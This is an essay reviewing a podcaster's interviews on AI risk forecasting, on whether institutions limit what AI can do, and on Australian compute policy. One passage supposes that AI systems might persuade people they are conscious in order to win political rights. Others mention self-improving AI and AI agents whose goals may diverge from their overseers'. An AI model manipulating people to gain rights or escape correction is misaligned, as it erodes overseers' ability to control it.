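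Counting future generations makes Deutsch's worry much harder to dismiss. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives instead of 8,000. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth far more than the world produces in a year.

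This larger figure depends on some very uncertain assumptions. If other dangers would end humanity in about a thousand years anyway, the expected loss falls to 100,000 future lives. People also disagree about whether preventing someone from ever existing is as bad as letting a living person die, or bad at all. The value of any particular policy depends on how much it reduces the risk, which may be very little.

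Pinker defended the use of probabilities by pointing to prediction markets, where people bet on events such as whether the president of Harvard will have to resign. Prices in these markets respond sensibly to news, and over many bets, people whose probabilities are accurate make money. He also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that pundits with big ideas made worse predictions than careful people who put numbers on their beliefs and adjusted them as they learned more. Deutsch thought that successful bettors made money from knowledge, and that a good explanation is better than extrapolating a trend.

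Pinker's evidence shows that probabilities for single events can be meaningful, but it doesn't show that anyone's p(doom) is accurate. Forecasters learn how good they are from many questions with known answers, but human extinction can happen only once. A prediction market can't help much either, because nobody who bet on extinction could collect if they won.

A government that allows companies to build more powerful AI is still acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, even if nobody has put a probability on it.

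### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Researchers had tried to apply Tetlock's methods to this question the year before the dialogue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute says the 169 participants went through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

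| Median forecast for 2100, all causes | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. They had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other, but few people changed their minds.

Both sets of numbers have limitations. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement often already worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities. Still, an effect close to that size would support Deutsch's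 suspicion that some of these numbers mean very little.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

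The institute's results don't show that the superforecasters were also wrong about the danger. Across all the short-run questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they saw. A safer conclusion is that the superforecasters' good record elsewhere is not much reason to trust their low estimates for AI.

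### Taleb on extreme events

Nassim Taleb, who has perhaps influenced Walker more than any other thinker, rejects this sort of forecasting for different reasons. Walker asked him why in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan* (September 2024). "Extremistan" is Taleb's name for areas of life, such as wars, pandemics and wealth, in which a few extreme cases can outweigh everything else. Human height is different, because nobody is tall enough to outweigh everyone else.

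In Extremistan there is no typical large event. In Taleb's example, companies with sales above $10 million might average $15 million, and those above $100 million might average $150 million, so the average rises with the threshold. A yes-or-no forecast of war therefore leaves out most of what matters, because a war could kill two people or 600,000. Walker suggested that such forecasts must have some value, and Taleb acknowledged that elections are yes-or-no events.

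Extinction is also a yes-or-no event, so this objection weakens p(doom) less than it weakens forecasts of lesser AI disasters, which could be almost any size. Taleb's other point applies more directly. We should expect most periods in Extremistan to be quiet, so the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none is coming.

Taleb did not draw that conclusion himself. He favours strict precaution with technologies that could do irreversible harm that spreads everywhere, as he believes genetically modified crops could, but he would restrict only the use of such technologies, not research. Walker agreed that the AI of the time did not call for this, but asked about an AI on the verge of automating AI research, which could go on making itself smarter. Taleb said that robots couldn't climb stairs and that people could turn off their computers. Walker replied that most people who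 worry about AI don't see robotics as the obstacle, because a system that could improve itself could solve robotics much more easily. "Okay, then let's see if it can do that," Taleb said. Walker asked what we should do if it could, and Taleb said we could worry about it then.

Walker's argument was stronger in this exchange. Taleb's rule depends on a clear distinction between researching a technology and using it, and an AI that does AI research blurs that distinction. The dangerous step might happen in the laboratory, before anyone decided to release anything.

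### Questions that begin with "if"

Francis Fukuyama was unwilling even to speculate about AI's effects. He told Walker in 2025 that asking about them was like asking Thomas Edison about the effects of electricity, almost none of which Edison could have foreseen. Walker said he sympathised and would try more specific questions that relied on conditional predictions.

He had discussed the idea with Thornton in 2023. The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could predict the course of history, because nobody can predict what people will discover. But Popper accepted predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow", such as an economist's prediction of how a shortage will affect prices.

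The method had mixed success with Fukuyama. When Walker described a future in which millions of people believed that AIs were conscious and asked what would happen to the political order, Fukuyama wouldn't make a prediction. At first he also wouldn't say whether AI would help or hurt liberal democracy in China, but after Walker offered to break the question into smaller parts, he said that Chinese models trained on Chinese material probably wouldn't carry a Western bias. When Walker asked whether there was any point in thinking about these things, Fukuyama said there was, and that the big issue would be whether people give machines the power to make life-and-death decisions. He suspected that they eventually would.

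Deutsch had recommended much the same approach. He told Walker that it was reasonable to discuss what would happen if somebody built a computer that did such and such, but pointless to discuss the probabilities in people's minds. Conditional questions make it easier to see where people disagree. Pinker and Deutsch, for instance, disagree about what an AGI would want, and a single p(doom) from each of them would not have shown that. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how likely the condition is. A 10% chance of catastrophe given AGI is a much larger overall risk if AGI is nearly certain this century than if it is very unlikely.

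### Walker's own statements on the risk

Walker gives no p(doom) in either retrospective. In 2023 he came closest to stating a view when he described the objections he had wanted to raise with Deutsch and Pinker. He also told Thornton that he had come to see nuclear weapons as a real risk, and that such a risk could change what counts as a good career move. In the 2025 retrospective, Gross remarked that the podcast had hardly discussed whether AI would take over the world or destroy it. Walker explained why he had covered AI so little but didn't say how likely he thought either outcome was. His doubts about AGI by 2030 don't show how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because someone can think AGI is decades away and still expect it to be dangerous.

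## Whether people and institutions limit what AI can do

Walker questions whether a more intelligent system would be able to get more done, at least where governments are concerned. Most hopes and fears about AGI assume that it would. He expressed his doubts most clearly in his 2024 interview with Larry Summers, who directed the National Economic Council under President Obama after the 2008 financial crisis. Walker told Summers that the real constraints in that crisis were ones of "human social organisation", not a shortage of intelligence, and asked how much AGI would have helped.

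### What AGI could have done in 2008

His first example was "cram-down" legislation, which would have let bankruptcy judges reduce what homeowners owed on their mortgages. Walker said people knew it would help, but the administration could not find the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. His second example was proposals to turn debt into equity, with lenders writing off part of a loan in return for a share in the asset behind it. Economists knew this would help too, he said, but the government lacked the state capacity to negotiate the contracts and monitor them over time.

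Summers thought cram-down lacked votes partly because its effects were uncertain. Depending on its wording, it could have set off a wave of bankruptcies, given people a reason to stop paying debts they could afford, and made the crisis worse, and doubts like these slowed the bill down. He said much the same about Obama's fiscal stimulus, which most people now think was too small. In his view, the administration's economists settled on that size because they needed something that would get through Congress quickly, not because they had misjudged how much was needed. But more politicians would have backed the right size if economics had been able to show clearly what it was. Summers likes to point out that there are quack cures for the common cold and some cancers but none for broken arms or strep throat, because people unite behind a treatment that clearly works.

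Clear knowledge settles some arguments, but when people oppose a policy because it costs them money, better evidence may only strengthen their opposition. Cram-down would have moved losses from homeowners to lenders, and lenders would have learned from a perfect forecast exactly how much they stood to lose. Vaccines also fit Summers's argument poorly, since the evidence for many of them is very clear and plenty of people still refuse them.

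Summers said little about the debt-for-equity example, where AI would most obviously have helped. Much of the work of monitoring a huge number of similar contracts is clerical, and a government with capable AI agents might manage it with its existing staff. Walker treated votes and administration as the same sort of constraint, but AI could relieve a shortage of administrators long before it could make up for a lack of votes.

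He had also asked whether a central bank with AGI could prevent most financial instability, or whether economies have chaotic tipping points that no amount of intelligence can foresee. Summers replied that weather is chaotic too, yet each decade forecasters can see about a day further ahead with the same accuracy. He guessed that economists are also far short of the limit of what they can predict. His one reservation was that economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, affect what they predict.

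### Political knowledge and delegation

Fukuyama was more sceptical. Walker asked him to imagine that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given him a preview of a superintelligence, and asked whether it could come up with a better political order than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it probably couldn't. He said mathematically minded people often get this wrong, because political intelligence depends completely on context. A policy that works in China may be impossible in India, or possible in only some Indian states, because of local traditions and how it affects different classes of people. He added that the best leaders draw on experiences that help them empathise with people. He thought a computer would struggle to extract all this from its surroundings and give each part its proper weight.

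This seems too strong as a claim about what AI can know. People write a lot about local politics, and an AI system that talks with millions of them might learn things about their grievances that no leader could. But Fukuyama's two other arguments don't depend on what the machine knows. He believes political orders come from trial and error, and a trial in politics can last for years, however quickly someone designs it. He also said nobody will want to give up power. If the machine recommended handing decisions to smart machines or smart oligarchs, people would have to agree, and they probably wouldn't.

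Later in the conversation Fukuyama explained his interest in delegation, which he considers one of the central problems of management and government. In the late 1990s he and a colleague at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied whether the US Army could learn from Silicon Valley's flat organisations. They found that after Vietnam the army had already borrowed a German doctrine, *Auftragstaktik*, under which generals set only the broad direction and junior officers decide how to carry it out, because the lieutenant attacking a village knows what is happening there and the general doesn't. Toyota likewise gave every worker on its assembly line a cord that could stop the whole line. Fukuyama traces the reasoning behind delegation to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that nearly all useful economic information is local.

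Walker asked whether bureaucracies that delegate well have more state capacity. Fukuyama said they do, and that the right amount of delegation depends on how capable the staff are. The Federal Reserve can leave a lot to its staff of economists with doctorates, while airport security screeners need simple rules.

If ability is the test, governments should delegate more to AI as it improves. But the examples also depend on the lieutenant and the factory worker wanting roughly what their superiors want, and on someone being able to discipline them if they don't. Neither condition is certain for an AI system. Hayek's point is a much stronger argument against one central machine running everything than against thousands of copies working in local offices.

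### Whether AIs could win rights by persuasion

AI may also be able to influence human institutions more easily than this suggests. Walker suggested to Fukuyama that an AI with no inner experience might still convince people that it was conscious, and that "on some level that's all that really matters to politics". He mentioned Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that one of the company's early models was conscious. Later models will be much more persuasive, so they might demand political rights and get them.

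When Walker asked whether machines might get rights, Fukuyama replied, "Well, yeah, maybe." Fukuyama cares a good deal about whether a machine's feelings are real. He thinks the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its behaviour is distinguishable from a person's, is ridiculous, because a program can imitate anger without feeling any. But this objection is about whether machines deserve rights, not whether they might get them, and voters are no more able than Fukuyama to check what a machine feels.

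Fukuyama was more concerned about whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions. That seems the better question, since officials could let an AI control a welfare system or a weapon without giving it any rights, if they found it convenient. Rights would matter more for whether people could later take that power back.

### What the Manhattan Project shows about organisation

The history of the atomic bomb shows how much difference organisation can make to a technology. In *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (July 2023), Walker spent much of the conversation on how the Americans built it so quickly. Rhodes said that scientists had made most of the necessary discoveries before the project began, leaving an enormous engineering job that involved about 600,000 people during the war.

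Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, toured American campuses recruiting in late 1942 and early 1943. He took each physicist for a walk and said he couldn't describe the work, but that it would end the war and might end all war. Walker suggested that the project had also imported a social network, so nobody had to start from scratch. Rhodes agreed that the European physicists in particular were old friends used to working together.

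Rhodes gives even more credit to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. He thinks that without Oppenheimer the bomb might not have been ready before the war ended, but without Groves it would not have been built at all. Groves had concrete poured for factory floors before he knew what would go on them. When scientists offered four ways to make the material for a bomb and nobody knew which would work best, he built all four. Copper was short because the army needed it for bullets, so he borrowed tons of silver from the government's vaults for electrical wiring and returned nearly all of it after the war.

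To do all this, Groves needed money, authority and a willingness to waste some of both, but he didn't need to be a better physicist than the Germans. An AI that could match every scientist at Los Alamos would also have needed someone to get it the silver.

The secrecy was less impressive than the engineering. The public didn't learn about the bomb until the end of the war, but Stalin had at least 20 or 30 spies inside the project, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on the measurements of each shell of the plutonium device. A Soviet scientist also noticed that American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb. But Stalin suspected that his own scientists were lying or that the Americans were feeding them disinformation, and Rhodes says he didn't start on a bomb until Hiroshima. (Historians usually date a small Soviet programme to 1943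 and the all-out effort to August 1945.) Stalin's lack of trust kept him from acting on the information he had, which fits Walker's argument about 2008 rather well.

### Chinese spies and nationalised laboratories

In his interview with Summers, Walker described the Soviet spies and then said there was "no way" that the Chinese Communist Party wasn't already infiltrating the major AI laboratories in the United States and Britain and stealing their work. He added "right?", but he stated this as a confident premise. His argument was historical. The Soviet case makes Chinese espionage likely, since the motive is similar and the laboratories are easier targets than Los Alamos was, but we can't tell from it what anyone has stolen.

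Summers didn't dispute the premise, but he said the free flow of information is part of what keeps America ahead, so some controls could do more harm than good. He also doubted how much a spy can learn. In the early nineteenth century, Americans could get blueprints of British textile factories but still struggled to make a factory work, because much of the knowledge wasn't in the blueprints.

This argument is good for research methods but poor for finished models. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them and has enough chips can run it without knowing how to train another. Earlier in the interview, Summers had used the textile example to make nearly the opposite point, that with AI "what's known anywhere is likely to be known everywhere". If AI can supply the know-how that a blueprint leaves out, stolen blueprints become more valuable.

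Walker then asked for a "Larry Summers checklist" of the conditions under which the government should nationalise AI. Summers rejected the premise that it should do so at some point. He said computing had been central to national security since the 1960s, but nationalising it would never have been a good idea. He added that the government put a man on the moon by exerting enormous control over the project without nationalising it. He was open to public ownership of some things, but when Walker asked which parts of the AI production line were best suited to it, he had no clear idea. He preferred that officials stay close to the main companies and try several approaches, because a single fixed structure could do a lot of damage if it was misguided.

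The moon landing is weaker support than it looks because the government was the only customer for the rockets, so contractors had to do what it wanted. AI companies have private investors and more than a billion users, so officials have less control over them unless they pass laws.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

When Walker asked Rhodes how far the analogy between the bomb and AGI holds, Rhodes instead said that the moral panic over AI reminded him of earlier alarms over novels, films, comic books and video games. He expected it to settle down, though he worried about a world in which nobody could tell lies from truth. He had thought about AI only "a little", and his answer doesn't deal with machines that act by themselves, for example by conducting research, which people didn't fear in the earlier cases.

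The bomb is a poor guide to AI in other ways. Groves had one customer and a definite end point, and Walker said the project was not set up for repeated innovation. AI companies compete to sell a product they keep improving. A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to guard. Training a leading AI model takes scarce chips and a lot of power, but copying it afterwards costs almost nothing.

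The later part of nuclear history may carry over best to AI. In the 1960s many people expected 20 or 30 countries to have the bomb within a decade or so, but today nine do. Rhodes said that most of the countries that could have built one decided it wasn't in their interest, helped by American protection and by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. So governments can decline a powerful technology, but these governments did so after seeing Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed. Rhodes also attributes the absence of nuclear war since then largely to "dumb luck".

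### Australia's public service, and Wood on regulation

Walker has also asked this question about Australian institutions. In 2025, he raised AGI and the public service with Ken Henry, the former Treasury head. In June 2026, he described the political scientist Patrick Weller's studies of cabinet government as useful for predicting how governments will respond to and use powerful technologies. He wrote that he had learned from Weller's work about the "human bottlenecks" in these institutions.

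That same month Walker asked Wood about the Productivity Commission, "Is intelligence the bottleneck for you?" She said it wasn't. Her staff use AI for research, coding and summarising submissions, and a transformative model would do these tasks a little better and faster. She said the big change would come only if AI ran an entire inquiry, including consultations and recommendations to government, in which case she and her colleagues wouldn't have jobs. Her answer suggests that even a very large improvement in AI can bring an organisation only small benefits until it rebuilds itself around the technology.

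Wood therefore regards adoption as the "main game" for Australian policy. She thought something like the agricultural extension service might help small businesses with AI. For about a century, governments have used these services to send advisers to farmers to tell them about crop varieties and pest control. The services worked best when the advisers also reported farmers' problems to researchers. She supported consulting workers about new technology but would worry if unions gained a veto over it.

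Wood opposed an Australian AI Act. She thought existing laws covered product safety, privacy, defamation and most other likely harms, so she would look for gaps and fill them. Walker played devil's advocate and asked what would make this approach wrong. Wood said it would fail if AI posed many risks outside those laws, and she took the existential risks seriously. But she said an Australian statute couldn't prevent a catastrophe that began overseas, in which "we will get taken out in the crossfire". She put more hope in international agreements and in Australia's new AI Safety Institute, which works with similar bodies abroad.

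Walker was then unusually direct about extinction. He had admired a speech by Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, on why economists should take it into account. Walker told Wood that he thinks the social discount rate should be zero or close to it, meaning that the welfare of people in the far future should count about as much as ours. He said a measure of progress should therefore include the "hazard rate" of new technologies as well as economic growth. But he said nobody knows how to calculate that rate, and an estimate that was too high could lead to sacrificing a lot of growth. He called himself "nihilistic" about the problem. When Wood said that any significant chance of doom justified sensible precautions, though, he replied that "directionally we should be investing more", and she agreed.

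### Compute as leverage

Walker's main Australian project is about data centres, the subject of his essay with e61 and the compute series. He disclosed that Charlton, the first guest in the series, co-founded e61 before entering parliament and no longer has a role at the organisation.

Charlton explained a weak point in the economic case. Perhaps 5 to 10 cents of each dollar a customer spends on AI goes on energy, less than 10 on buildings and other infrastructure, and 20 to 30 on chips. The largest share goes to the companies that own the models. Australia would supply the cheap parts, and would earn unusual profits only if it could do so below the global marginal cost. Wood had told Walker in June that she doubted it could, because many countries can host data centres and few have Australia's iron ore. He thought she was probably right.

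Walker is more interested in the strategic question of who can use AI. In the series announcement, he says he has grown anxious about Australia's access to the best AI, which American companies control under American law. In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, none of them Australian. In June, it suspended two newer models for everyone because of US export controls on them. Under one possible response, "compute-for-access", Australia would offer AI companies quick approvals and grid connections in return for a guarantee that Australians get the same access as American customers. If access stopped, the contract might let Australia cut the power to the data centres or take over the chips.

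Walker concedes that no such contract would bind an American president. He expects it to work indirectly, by giving companies with billions of dollars in Australia a reason to lobby for it in Washington. But Anthropic couldn't prevent the June controls, even though they took away all its customers for those models, including the American ones. The threat would also put off investors, because a government with the right to seize the chips is less predictable, and Charlton told Walker that investors want predictability most.

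Walker raised the leverage argument with Wood, though he had called it tenuous himself. He compared compute to uranium, which Australia sells only to countries that accept strict conditions on its use. Wood thought the argument "a fairly long bow". She replied that few countries can supply uranium, whereas Australia might never have a large enough share of the world's compute to bargain with.

### The arithmetic of 10 to 15 gigawatts

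The share depends on how much Australia can build. Walker spent several weeks working out what 10 to 15 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 would require before recording with the energy economist Tim Nelson on 30 September 2026. He brought his calculations on a whiteboard. In March, Australia had only three data centres above 0.1 gigawatts.

A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so 10 to 15 gigawatts would use 88 to 131. The Climate Council (2026), an Australian advocacy group, puts the data centre industry's demand in 2030 at 12 terawatt-hours, or 6% of demand on the main grid, which implies a total of about 200. Walker's target is therefore 7 to 11 times that forecast and equal to between 44% and 66% of everything the grid is due to supply. (Counting the new data centres in the total as well, their share would be 32% to 41%. Both ranges assume that they run at full power all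 the time.)

This is why the Nelson episode discusses whether data centres could "eat half" of the grid, and whether the best place to train AI might be off the grid in the outback. An off-grid site wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection, but its power supply would still have to be built. If solar panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, supplying 10 gigawatts around the clock would take 40 gigawatts of panels, plus storage for the nights.

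Time may limit new data centres as much as power does, and the delay is partly a matter of permits and public consent. Walker cited a Carnegie Endowment estimate that a data centre in Australia takes 33 months to get power, compared with 24 in the United States and 22.5 in the United Arab Emirates. At that pace, a project would have to begin by April 2027 to be running at the start of 2030. Walker asked Charlton about cutting the wait to 24 months and about special zones with faster approvals. Charlton wanted a more efficient process but would not override local communities, and Walker agreed that losing public support would cause delays.

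### What Walker advocates, and the place of safety

In the announcement, Walker states as fact that AI will be at least as big as the internet, though he had given Wood odds a little short of certainty. He says that where Australia could matter in the AI economy may be the most important question the country faces, and calls compute an "obvious answer", at least to begin with. He favours taking a large build-out seriously, and soon. But he says he is not advocating compute-for-access specifically, and he raised special zones and a tax on compute only as questions. He has not endorsed subsidies either, and he gave Wood an extra argument against them, that subsidising data centres for resilience might only shift Australia's dependence to imported chips.

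Safety gets little attention in the series. The announcement is about wealth, power and access, and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. When Walker asked Charlton how likely it was that a laboratory would reach some threshold of recursive self-improvement within five to ten years, Charlton said he didn't know and called the technology "in some ways incredibly dangerous". The conversation then moved on to his job. Walker discusses safety at greater length in the second episode, where he and Janet Egan consider whether hosting compute could give Australia influence over AI safety.

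In June, Wood argued against an AI Act on the grounds that Australian law can't reach dangerous systems built in other countries. Her case would be weaker if a company trained its models in the outback, because it would be building them under Australian law. Walker told Wood he had heard that Anthropic was looking for a second country for its training compute, and that it might be Australia or Japan. But Australia would be asking the same companies for safety conditions and guaranteed access, and each demand gives them another reason to build somewhere else.
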